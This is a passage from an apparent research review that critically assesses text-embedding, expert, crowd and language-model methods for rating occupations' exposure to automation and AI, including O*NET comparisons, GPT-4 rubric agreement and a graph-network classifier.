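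*Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach to Estimating KSA and Interest Job Analysis Ratings* (2023) predicts O*NET ratings for 963 occupations using only their descriptions and task statements. For each of 126 ratings, a regression identified which words go with high scores and then predicted the scores of occupations not used to fit it. The predictions' average correlations with O*NET's ratings were 0.74 for knowledge, 0.80 for skills, 0.75 for abilities and 0.84 for interests.

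These correlations are well above occ2vec's 0.56, even though the regressions used plain words and no ratings as inputs. O*NET's text therefore seems to contain most of the information needed to reproduce its ratings. Occ2vec probably does worse because it compares occupations with a short definition of each characteristic instead of learning from rated examples. But occ2vec is meant to score characteristics that nobody has rated yet, which a regression can't do because it needs rated examples.

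The researchers also applied their regressions to 229 occupations in a large organization. They found fairly high correlations between the profiles of occupations that experts had not matched, which is further evidence that different jobs have similar profiles.

### Routine tasks, AI and emotional intelligence

Mühlbach also wrote definitions of abstract, manual and routine tasks and compared the resulting scores with the standard indexes that economists build from O*NET. The rank correlations were 0.40 for abstract tasks, 0.84 for manual tasks and 0.64 for routine tasks. These checks aren't independent either, because the standard indexes combine O*NET items whose ratings are already in the vectors.

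The definitions also name some of the occupations that rank highest. The routine definition mentions bookkeeping and clerical work, and both bookkeeping clerks and general office clerks appear in the top ten. The manual definition mentions house-cleaners, and housekeeping cleaners rank seventh. The routine examples mainly show that the encoder can match an occupation to a definition that mentions it, though Mühlbach treats them as a success for the algorithm.

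Abstract tasks gave the weakest result. General office clerks and typists rank in the top ten for both abstract and routine tasks, although economists use the two categories to describe very different work. This may be because the definition of abstract tasks mentions computers that help with the "organization, and processing of information", which also fits a typist's job. The text-based and standard measures of routine work have almost the same relationship to wages, but that comparison uses smoothed curves. These can be similar even when the measures disagree about many individual occupations, as a correlation of 0.64 implies.

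To represent artificial intelligence, Mühlbach averaged the vectors of nine definitions from an engineering standard. Five of the definitions cover types of analytics, which may be why business intelligence analysts and statisticians score highest. He compared the scores with three existing measures of exposure, by Edward Felten and colleagues, Michael Webb, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

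| | Felten | Webb | Brynjolfsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| occ2vec | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Felten | | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Webb | | | 0.06 |

Mühlbach describes his measure as a mix of Felten's and Webb's with no clear relationship to Brynjolfsson's, but it correlates more strongly with Brynjolfsson's than with Webb's. The low correlations are only weak evidence against occ2vec, since the established measures hardly correlate with one another. A more basic problem is that a job can resemble a definition of AI because its workers build or use AI systems, whereas exposure depends on whether AI could do the job's tasks.

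Mühlbach advises researchers to use O*NET's scores wherever they exist and to keep occ2vec for new characteristics. He tried it on two, charisma and emotional intelligence. Therapists and psychologists fill the top four places for emotional intelligence, as expected, but insurance underwriters come fifth and investment fund managers sixth. Search marketing strategists rank in the top ten for abstract tasks, AI, charisma and emotional intelligence, perhaps because their vector is close to many definitions written in general language. Good agreement on O*NET's own attributes therefore doesn't guarantee sensible scores for the new characteristics that occ2vec was designed to measure.

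### Why agreement can't show that text is better

Even if a text-based measure were more accurate than the survey, a comparison that treats the survey as the truth would count every disagreement as an error in the text measure, including those where the survey was wrong.

The problem can be written as a formula. Let s be the survey's correlation with the true values, t the text measure's correlation with them, and r the correlation between the two measures' errors. The correlation between the survey and the text measure is then

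t × s + r × √(1 − t²) × √(1 − s²).

A text measure can agree with a survey because both are accurate or because they share errors. If the survey's correlation with the truth is 0.8, a text measure with a correlation of 0.9 and unrelated errors will agree with the survey at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A much worse text measure, with a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, will show the same agreement if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the survey's, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.72. To tell which text measure is better, researchers need a criterion, an outcome observed independently of the survey and the text measures, such as the job changes that Seegmiller and colleagues used.

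People and programs are likely to share errors when they read the same descriptions. O*NET's recent work on work styles, which are personality traits that affect job performance, used the same descriptions for both. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five experts on workplace personality and eight occupational analysts rated each of 125 occupations. Language models then rated the same occupations from the same edition of O*NET's occupational information.

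| Source of ratings | Average reliability across 21 work styles |
|---|---|
| Language models (three models, three runs each) | 0.98 |
| Experts (five per occupation) | 0.84 |
| Analysts (eight per occupation) | 0.78 |

Reliability here is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two similar groups of raters. Because the experts' reliability is 0.84, even a perfect measure would have an expected correlation of only √0.84, or about 0.92, with their average ratings. The models' reliability of 0.98 means their ratings agreed closely, but models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

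Ratings generated with the best prompt had an average correlation of 0.82 with the experts' ratings, ranging from 0.66 for dependability to 0.94 for leadership orientation. The prompt included example occupations chosen with the help of the experts' ratings, which could inflate the correlations. Putka and colleagues acknowledge this and made a separate estimate without the example occupations. They also adjusted the models' ratings to match the average and spread of the experts' ratings, which corrected the models' tendency to score too high.

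O*NET has adopted this method, and Putka and colleagues used it to produce work style ratings for 891 occupations. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Basic Interest Ratings*, Liu, Putka and colleagues (2026) followed a similar approach for 41 specific interests. Their prompts included task statements and O*NET's broader interest scores, which come partly from machine learning. They compared the early results with those same scores, and later with new expert ratings. Occ2vec used an edition of O*NET that predates these changes, so the changes complicate only later tests.

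### Matching employers' descriptions to O*NET

A more independent comparison uses descriptions of work from outside O*NET, collected in the Occupational Requirements Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs this survey to help the Social Security Administration decide disability claims. Interviewers ask employers which tasks workers in individual jobs have to do, and write down the answers in a loose format with a verb, an object and a purpose. Unlike the workers O*NET surveys, the employers don't choose from a prepared list, so they can mention tasks that O*NET lacks, but they can also forget some.

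Nestoriak and Oh (2025), in *What Makes Work from Home Work?*, matched 555,081 of these descriptions to 18,396 O*NET entries. They fine-tuned a small sentence encoder, which produces 384-dimensional vectors, on 812 pairs they had matched by hand. Each O*NET entry combined a task with an occupation title so that the encoder would favor similar tasks in similar occupations. They then assigned each employer's description to the O*NET entry with the highest cosine similarity.

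They estimated the quality of the matches by reading a sample of 230 matches and judging whether each was acceptable. The table shows how the result changes with the minimum similarity required.

| Minimum similarity | Acceptable matches | Descriptions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83.8% | none |
| 0.5 | 84.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 89.2% | 30.4% |
| 0.7 | 95.1% | 72.3% |
| 0.8 | all | 94.2% |

Nestoriak and Oh chose a cutoff of 0.5, which gives the estimate of 84.7%. A stricter cutoff would improve the matches but discard most of the data. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The estimate also depends on what the reviewers considered acceptable, and the two human coders in Meisenbacher and colleagues' study of job advertisements differed widely on that.

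The program matched 93% of the O*NET tasks to at least one employer's description, so it didn't put everything into a few popular categories. Only 40% of the matched pairs had the same occupation code. Some of the other 60% must be errors, but since most matches looked acceptable, many probably reflect tasks that several occupations share. For example, a bookkeeper and an office manager may both prepare invoices.

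Nestoriak and Oh next used O*NET's classification to assign the matched tasks to 37 general work activities, such as analyzing data or assisting others. The share of an occupation's workers who do an activity, according to employers, correlated at 0.69 with O*NET's importance ratings and at 0.70 with the share of workers who call the activity relevant. This is better evidence than occ2vec's correlations because the employers' answers played no part in O*NET's ratings, but it has some of the same weaknesses. The calculation pools all activities, even those common in most jobs, and the matching uses occupation titles, which favors tasks that O*NET already lists for that occupation.

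The survey's main advantage is that it describes individual jobs, while O*NET gives each occupation a single profile. It also records whether a job allows telework, which Nestoriak and Oh used as an outcome. Telework was available in 24% of customer service jobs and 65% of software development jobs. With other tasks held constant, jobs that involved communicating with coworkers were less likely to allow telework, by about 13 percentage points in customer service and about 22 points in software development.

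The pattern is much weaker across the whole economy. In data on about 102,000 jobs, those that involved assisting and caring for others were 6.8 points less likely to allow telework, but only 1.4 points less likely than other jobs in the same occupation. For communicating with coworkers, the difference within occupations was close to zero. Most of the relationship between tasks and telework therefore comes from differences between occupations, which O*NET can also detect. Wrong matches would also make differences within occupations look smaller than they are.

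Some results for single occupations seem to come from small samples or bad matches. Among about 500 software development jobs, those that involved operating vehicles or equipment appeared 85 points more likely to allow telework. Guiding subordinates also appeared among developers' most common activities. Nestoriak and Oh traced this to an O*NET task, "develop or direct software system testing", which O*NET's own classification counts as guiding subordinates, so even a correct match can put a task in the wrong category.

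The published version, *Work from Home* (2026), suggests using the data to study other employer decisions about how to combine tasks into jobs. In a poster, *Classifying Job Tasks Using a Sentence-Transformer Model*, Nestoriak and Oh also propose using the data as a benchmark for studies of generative AI use, many of which report results only by occupation.

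## How do experts and language models rate occupations for automation?

Researchers usually compare embedding-based measures of automation with exposure ratings, in which people or language models judge what a technology could do. O*NET doesn't collect these ratings, so each research team has used its own question, raters and method for turning the answers into occupation scores.

### Labeling whole occupations

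Some of the best-known ratings come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions and task lists of 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labeled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

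To extend the labels to 702 occupations, they picked nine O*NET items for three kinds of work that they expected machines to struggle with for another decade or two:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

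A classifier learned from the 70 labeled occupations how these nine scores relate to the labels. It then calculated a number f from each occupation's scores and converted f into a probability of automation, σ(f), with the same function σ that Word2Vec uses.

Frey and Osborne let f be a flexible curve, so an item can matter more at some levels than at others. Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. This share measures exposure to automation and is not a forecast of job losses.

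To check the classifier, they repeatedly trained it on half of the labels and tested it on the other half. It scored an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the O*NET scores, but the labels could still be wrong. The test also used only the clear cases, and the other 632 occupations are probably harder to classify.

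### Asking experts about single tasks

Few jobs are either fully automatable or not automatable at all, so Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked about tasks rather than whole occupations. They collected 4,599 ratings from 156 academic and industry experts in machine learning, robotics and AI. Each expert saw the five most important tasks for each of five occupations from a list of 70, and answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" Because the question was about the present, the experts didn't have to forecast. Answers ran from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today), and experts could also answer "unsure".

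The researchers combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates each expert's reliability from their agreement with the others. This limits the effect of careless answers, but it could also reduce the influence of an expert who knows about a system the others haven't heard of.

The ratings cover 350 of the roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, five from each of 70 occupations, and a second model predicted the rest. O*NET groups similar tasks from different occupations into about 2,000 work activities, such as routing mail, and the model predicted each activity's rating from skill, knowledge and ability scores. O*NET has those scores only for occupations, so each task took its occupation's scores. An air traffic controller's paperwork therefore has the same scores as keeping aircraft apart. An occupation's final score is the average of its activities' ratings, weighted by importance.

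The predictions were only modestly better than giving every activity the average rating. The best model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating for 64.5% of activities, compared with 57.5% using the average. Some of the occupation scores are also surprising. Air traffic controllers score 2.93, close to "mostly automatable", and preschool teachers score 1.71. With predictions this uncertain, the score for an occupation that no expert rated is weak evidence of how automatable it is.

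### Asking crowd workers

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, avoided this kind of prediction by having people rate all 2,069 work activities through CrowdFlower, a website that paid people to do small online tasks. Ten people scored each activity, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. For each activity, raters said how far they agreed with 23 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One criterion is whether an activity's inputs and results can be recorded well enough for a machine to learn how they are connected. In principle, raters need to know little about machine learning to judge such statements.

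The average answer is the activity's "suitability for machine learning". Each task is scored from its activities, and an occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. This averaging removed most of the differences between scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, half of all occupations fell between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists had the lowest score, 2.78, and concierges the highest, 3.90. A few raters reading a statement differently could change a score by a tenth of a point, which can move an occupation from the bottom quarter to the top.

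The narrow spread also led Brynjolfsson and colleagues to expect that machine learning would reorganize jobs more often than replace them, because nearly every occupation mixes suitable tasks with unsuitable ones.

Crowd workers also supplied judgments for the AI Occupational Exposure index, but these were not about jobs or tasks at all. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, explain how it works. The index starts from ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and the 52 abilities that O*NET scores, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site similar to CrowdFlower, judged how closely each application relates to each ability, according to *Follow the money* (2024). The exposure of ability j is the sum of its scores x_ij over the ten applications:

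A_j = Σ_i x_ij.

The exposure of occupation k is then a weighted average over the abilities:

AIOE_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk).

L_jk and I_jk are O*NET's scores for the ability's prevalence and importance in the occupation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2. For a bookkeeping clerk, L × I is 16 for comprehension and 2 for steadiness, so the clerk's score is (6 × 16 + 2 × 2)/18 = 5.6. For a surgeon, L × I is 20 and 25, so the score is (6 × 20 + 2 × 25)/45 = 3.8. The surgeon needs more written comprehension than the clerk but gets a lower score, because steadiness has low exposure and makes up more than half of the surgeon's total weight.

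All the differences between occupations in this index come from O*NET's ability scores, which trained analysts assign. The crowd's answers only determine how much each ability counts. This may be why the choice of technology affects the scores so little. When Felten and colleagues dropped every application except language modeling, the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, although telemarketers replaced genetic counselors at the top of the list. The index seems to separate desk work from physical work well, but to be much less informative about which technology affects which desk job.

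*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) repeats the procedure for 16 robot capabilities, with a language model in place of the crowd. The model rated each of the 832 pairs of capability and ability 20 times, five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Averaging the ratings reduces random variation but does not correct mistakes that the model makes in every role.

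### A rubric for language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rubric that both people and a language model could apply. Under the rubric, a task is exposed if a language model would let a worker finish it in half the time or less with equal quality. Most of the research team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

| Label | What would halve the time | Example from the rubric |
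|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing in the rubric | Repairing products that failed inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot such as ChatGPT alone | Applying theory to create new technology |
| E2 | Additional software built on the language model | Prescribing medication for allergies |
| E3 | The language model plus a system that handles images | Reading text from PDFs |

One sample task in the rubric is an allergist prescribing antihistamines and similar medication. A rater first considers whether the chatbot alone could halve the time, and then whether software built on it could. The rubric's answer is E2, with the explanation that the model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but a human still has to make the final decision. The explanation doesn't estimate how long prescribing takes with or without the software, so even this sample answer is based more on a general impression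 than on the 50% rule.

Each occupation gets three scores. The first, α, counts only E1 tasks. The second, β, adds half of the E2 tasks, and the third, ζ, adds all of them. (E3 tasks count as E2.) Core tasks have twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose an occupation has three core tasks, rated E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks, both rated E1. The weights add up to 8, so

- α = (2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.50
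- β = (2 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.63
- ζ = (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

The estimated share of exposed workers depends heavily on the choice between these scores. According to the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With additional software, the share is up to 49%.

### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the technology but, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, didn't come from a wide range of occupations. They mostly rated work activities without knowing which occupations these belonged to. For example, the activity of executing financial transactions covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks and an online merchant who e-mails confirmations. But GPT-4 rated each of the roughly 19,000 tasks together with its occupation.

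The table compares the two sets of ratings. The third column gives the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each label appears in each set.

| What counts as exposed | Agreement | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 only (α) | 80.8% | 75% | 0.22 |
| E1 fully, E2 as half (β) | 65.6% | 39% | 0.59 |
| E1 and E2 (ζ) | 82.1% | 50% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement in the first row is not far above chance. People marked 15% of tasks as E1 and GPT-4 marked 14%, so random labels at those rates would match 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 = 75% of the time. People and GPT-4 broadly agreed on which tasks a language model could speed up with the help of other software, but they hardly agreed on which ones it could speed up alone.

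With a slightly different prompt, GPT-4 gave the same β rating to only 76% of tasks, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.71. Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted the prompt to make GPT-4's ratings match a sample of human labels, so ratings from an untuned prompt would probably match human ratings less closely.

Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed more closely on whole occupations than on single tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the random errors, but not a consistent tendency to rate high or low. When both E1 and E2 counted as exposed, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed and people rated only 15 that way. Many disagreements involved tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as negotiations, or where rules or norms call for human judgment, such as counseling. The study treats neither set of ratings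 as the truth.

### Why the ratings aren't independent

These raters mostly judged short descriptions from O*NET, and none of them watched a machine try to do the work. The researchers then used other parts of O*NET to turn the judgments into occupation scores.

| Ratings | Who judged | What they judged | What O*NET added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | The authors and other researchers | Descriptions and task lists | Nine items |
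| Duckworth and colleagues | AI experts | Task statements | Skills, knowledge, abilities, importance |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Crowd workers | Work activities | Task importance |
| Felten and colleagues | Crowd workers | Abilities | Ability scores |
| Eloundou and colleagues | The authors, contractors and GPT-4 | Tasks and work activities | Core and supplemental labels |

If O*NET describes an occupation badly, several of these ratings will probably be wrong about it in similar ways, and so will an embedding of the same task statements. An embedding and a rating can therefore agree because they share errors, as an embedding and a survey can. Some of the studies also share researchers. Michael Osborne worked on the first two studies in the table, and Daniel Rock worked on both the suitability scores and the language model rubric, which builds on those scores.

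Ratings that draw on the same material can still measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues tried to predict their human ratings of 680 occupations from wages and a set of earlier measures, including routine task scores and measures made from patents. Together these explained 71% of the variation. But with the other measures held constant, Felten and colleagues' index had no clear relationship with the new ratings, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities had a slightly negative one. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines of any kind could take over a whole job, while Eloundou and colleagues used a rubric for whether a language model could speed up its tasks, which rules out most physical work.

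Ratings may also depend more on the general type of occupation than on its individual tasks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), O*NET's scores for basic skills explained 53% of the variation in high exposure when the ratings came from a rubric, but only 8.5% when the measure came from simulations. Programming was the strongest predictor of the rubric ratings. The gap may arise because rubric raters tend to rate any job involving code as highly exposed, or because the simulation results are noisier.

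Ratings also go out of date. In 2013, Frey and Osborne placed science occupations at low risk because they require creativity, and gave mathematicians as an example. In 2023, GPT-4 rated every one of mathematicians' tasks as E1. The 2023 rubric is now out of date too, since it describes a model that can take in only 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned in 2018 that their own rubric would need updating. A study that compares embeddings with published ratings in 2026 may therefore be using judgments about the technology of 2013.

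### Is a language model's rating a measurement?

Language models make it much easier to repeat the work. At one minute per task, one person would need more than 300 hours to rate the 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET 30.2, and a panel of five would need more than 1,500 hours in total. A model can rate all of them, including tasks in occupations that few experts know, and repeat the ratings when the technology changes. It also applies the same instructions to every task, while a panel may divide the work among people with different standards.

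Some projects combine ratings by experts and language models. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index of exposure to generative AI draws on 52,558 judgments by workers, an expert panel and a language model.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that a model's unaided rating shouldn't count as a measurement. In statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence. A model given only a task description and a rubric can draw only on its training, which may be out of date, and nobody can check the basis for its answer. They want ratings for public policy to use outside evidence, include reasoning that others can inspect, and be repeated regularly.

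Their main evidence is that unaided ratings are unstable. When they changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0 to 1, more than 20% of the labels changed. They then built a version that searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for evidence before it answers. It also receives O*NET's survey answers about working conditions, such as how much a job depends on face-to-face contact. With this material, fewer than 1.6% of the labels changed.

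Stability is a weak test of accuracy, however. A model given the same articles each time will tend to give the same answer, even if the articles exaggerate what AI can do. Setting the temperature to 0 or averaging several runs can also make unaided ratings more stable. Neither method addresses the effect of the prompt's wording, which changed about a quarter of GPT-4's β ratings in the 2023 study.

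In a second test, five annotators chose which label they preferred in 200 cases where the two versions disagreed, without seeing the models' reasons. The majority chose the label based on evidence in 70.1% of cases and the unaided one in 24.3%. But the annotators were the authors and members of their research group, and they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence also lowered the models' ratings, with many more tasks rated E0. This may correct a tendency to overrate AI, but it may also reflect thin news coverage of some occupations, which Mouchel and colleagues list as a limitation.

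They consider two alternatives. One is to use the strongest commercial model, since judging what AI can do is hard, but they reject this because outsiders can't inspect its reasoning or training data. The other is to replace ratings with records of how people use AI, but those records miss work that AI could do in places that have been slow to adopt it.

Much of their criticism applies to human ratings too. Frey and Osborne's labels and the crowd workers' answers were also opinions, which nobody checked against a machine's performance on the task. Human experts can at least draw on experience of the work or the technology and explain their answers, although most of these studies published only scores. Mouchel and colleagues accept that no true exposure labels exist and claim only that their version is easier to defend. A model's ratings are still judgments even when they are based on evidence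 it has looked up.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: the researcher's note says the tool refused the International Labour Organization paper as "not to be used", and that the text came from a copy on another site, pending confirmation. I saw no confirmation, so I did not draw on that copy. The index appears only as your brief describes it, and the section does not cover where workers and experts differed. If you confirm the paper may be used, that passage can be added.*

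## Can Word2Vec and Doc2Vec features pick out the occupations at risk?

Frey and Osborne used O*NET's numerical ratings to extend their hand-made labels to other occupations. The text of the task statements could serve the same purpose. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Being Automated or Not?*, tested this with Word2Vec, Doc2Vec and a neural network that connects occupations through shared skills. (This team, from the University of Technology Sydney, is not the one that built the occupational translator.)

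They preferred text because they considered O*NET's importance and level ratings too coarse to show how technologies affect different occupations. An importance rating of 4 is the same number whether the task is filing or surgery. The objection is weaker for ratings of a named attribute, such as manual dexterity, because the number then has a definite meaning. Task statements, however, describe what workers do but not how much each task matters.

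### How the model works

The network contains 910 occupations and 135 skills, with 13,222 links between them. On average, an occupation is linked to about 15 skills and a skill to about 98 occupations. A link is either present or absent, so unlike O*NET's level ratings, it doesn't record how much of a skill the job needs.

Xu and colleagues represented each skill and occupation as a vector. For the skills, they started with pretrained GloVe word vectors and trained them further with Word2Vec on the task statements, because the statements are too short to train good word vectors from scratch. If a skill name had several words, they added up the word vectors. They then used Doc2Vec, starting from the same word vectors, to train one vector for each occupation's task statements.

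The network updates all of these vectors in steps called layers. In layer l, the vector h of an occupation or skill v becomes

h_v(l) = COMBINE[h_v(l−1), σ(W(l) × AGG{h_u(l−1) for every u linked to v})].

AGG merges the vectors of v's neighbors, for example by averaging them. W is a matrix of learned weights. Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, not the probability function from earlier sections. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. COMBINE attaches the result to v's own vector.

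Suppose, with invented numbers, that bookkeeping clerks have the vector (1, 2) and are linked to two skills with the vectors (4, 1) and (2, −3). The average of the skill vectors is (3, −1). If W leaves the average unchanged, ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, giving (3, 0). Appending this to the clerks' original vector gives (1, 2, 3, 0).

After one layer, an occupation's vector contains information about its skills. The second layer adds information about other occupations that share those skills, which the first layer has already added to the skills' vectors. The last stage converts each occupation's vector into a probability that the occupation is automatable. These calculations include all 910 occupations during training, although only 112 have labels.

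### Ten correct answers out of eleven

Xu and colleagues selected 56 automatable and 56 non-automatable occupations, using labels from Frey and Osborne and from a 2018 expert assessment by Ben Vermeulen and colleagues. They left out some occupations that were very similar, such as web developers and software programmers. They compared the graph model with four standard classifiers, all based on decision trees.

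| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Correct answers (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 20 of 28 |
| Random forest | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.714 | 21 of 28 |
| LightGBM | 0.750 | 0.684 | 0.929 | 21 of 28 |
| AdaBoost | 0.857 | 0.813 | 0.929 | 24 of 28 |
| Graph model | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 10 of 11 |

The last column is a reconstruction, because the paper gives no counts. The graph model's recall of 0.875 fits 7 of 8 automatable occupations found, and its precision of 1.000 means that it raised no false alarms. If the test also included x non-automatable occupations, all classified correctly, then

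(7 + x)/(8 + x) = 0.909,

which makes x equal to 3. AdaBoost's recall of 0.929 is 13/14 and its precision is 13/16, so it missed one automatable occupation and raised three false alarms. An accuracy of 0.857 then requires 11 correct rejections, for a total of 24 out of 28.

Multiples of these counts would also fit, but Xu and colleagues say they used a tenth of the 112 labeled occupations for testing, or about 11. The baselines' 28 is a quarter of 112, so the baselines seem to have been tested on a different, larger set.

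The results give no statistical support for the paper's statement that the graph model performs "significantly better" than AdaBoost. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap almost completely, at roughly 0.62 to 0.98 for the graph model and 0.69 to 0.94 for AdaBoost. One more mistake would have lowered the graph model's accuracy to 0.818, below AdaBoost's. If the two methods' five mistakes had been distributed at random among their 39 answers, the graph model would have made no more than one of them about 56% of the time.

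The two tests also differed in difficulty. In the reconstruction, 8 of the graph model's 11 occupations were automatable, so a program that called every occupation automatable would have scored 73% on that test, compared with 50% on the baselines' test. The paper presents the graph model's perfect precision as protection against alarming workers in safe occupations, but its test included only three such occupations.

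Repeating the experiment on many random splits would have given a much better estimate. Frey and Osborne did this 100 times with only 70 labels.

### Missing comparisons

All four baselines used the same embeddings as the graph model. None used O*NET's numerical ratings, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that text works better than numbers. The ratings would have been a strong baseline. In *The Future of Employment*, even a simple linear model of nine ratings ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one 83% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the accuracies above, because it measures ranking and comes from different occupations.

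The baselines also received the embeddings in an awkward form. Xu and colleagues joined each occupation's task vector and skill vectors end to end, then padded the shorter lists with zeros so that all were the same length. With 200 numbers per vector, an occupation with 15 skills would have 3,200 numbers, but the classifiers had fewer than 100 labeled examples to learn from. Averaging the skill vectors would have been fairer.

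The researchers also did not run the graph model without the text, for example by starting from random vectors. So even if its advantage is real, it could come entirely from the skill links.

### The problem with expert labels

Expert labels raise the same problem as survey ratings. A test against them measures only agreement, so it cannot show that the text features are better than expert judgment. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that classified every occupation correctly would score 90%, while one that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

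Expert labels are less of a problem for training a model than for testing it. If the experts' mistakes are random, a model can partly correct them by learning the general pattern. Frey and Osborne expected this and treated their own labels as noisy measurements of the truth. But a model will also learn any mistake the experts made consistently, such as underrating what software can do in conversation. Only evidence from outside the labels, such as whether firms later automated the work, can show whether the model corrected the experts' mistakes or learned them.

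The labels also weren't independent of the text, because Frey and Osborne had read the same kind of task statements that Doc2Vec processed. A high score could therefore show only that the vectors preserve what the experts noticed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that expert labels are subjective and that the shortage of better data limits their study.

### Are a quarter of occupations at risk?

Xu and colleagues then applied the model to the 798 occupations without labels. File clerks had the highest risk, 0.7002, followed by real estate brokers at 0.6968 and word processors and typists at 0.6943. Five occupations in the top ten tied at 0.6938: transportation engineers, credit analysts, auto damage appraisers, insurance underwriters and tax examiners. The result for transportation engineers is surprising because Frey and Osborne considered engineering hard to automate.

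The paper counts an occupation as at risk if its score is above 0.69, which gives 230 of the 910 occupations, or 25.3%. (If all 230 come from the 798 unlabeled occupations, they make up 28.8% of those.) The 220 below the top ten must score between 0.6900 and 0.6938, a range far too narrow to rank them meaningfully. The model seems to give a large group of occupations nearly the same score. ReLU might be the cause, because occupations become indistinguishable once it sets all their values to zero.

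The result therefore depends almost entirely on the cut-off. At 0.695, only two occupations would be at risk. Xu and colleagues say they took 0.69 from Frey and Osborne, who used 0.7. At 0.7, file clerks would be the only occupation at risk, and the share would fall from 25.3% to 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues find 25.3% reasonable because it lies between Frey and Osborne's 47% and a 9% estimate by Melanie Arntz and colleagues. But those two figures are shares of employment, while 25.3% is a share of occupations, so it counts file clerks as much as cashiers. Even if the figures were comparable, a number between two conflicting estimates could still be wrong.

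### The check against projected job losses

Xu and colleagues checked their risk scores against outside data, using 29 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected to lose the most jobs between 2020 and 2030. They assumed that a risk above 50% would reduce employment, and 22 of the 29 occupations (76%) scored above that level. They name three of the other seven: customer service representatives at 0.1%, computer programmers at 8.15%, and inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers at 7.5%.

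The paper calls these three "obviously automated safe" and suggests that the expert criteria explain the mismatch, since customer service involves persuasion and settling disputes. But Frey and Osborne, who devised those criteria, gave customer service representatives a 0.55 probability of automation and programmers 0.48. The near-zero scores must therefore have another cause, either in the model or in its labels.

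The paper's other explanation is that demand for customer service workers may fall because AI chat agents can answer simple questions. That is automation, so it counts against the model's score. *Granular AI Risk Modelling from Tasks to Occupations And Workforce Implications* (Xu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the 2022 results, describes large effects of AI on both customer service and programming. AI assistants have made customer service agents more productive, and coding assistants have sped up programming, with early signs of less entry-level hiring.

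A fair check would start with the share of occupations not on the list that score above 0.50, which the paper doesn't report. If that share is also 76%, the model can't distinguish declining occupations from the rest. The check should also use one cut-off chosen in advance, instead of 0.69 for "at risk" and 0.50 for decline. It should exclude occupations whose labels the model saw in training, and apply the same test to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

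Actual employment would be a better outcome measure than projections, which are themselves forecasts. Percentage changes would also be better than a list of the largest job losses, which favors big occupations. Even then, some declines would have other causes, such as trade or falling demand.

### What the later thesis changed

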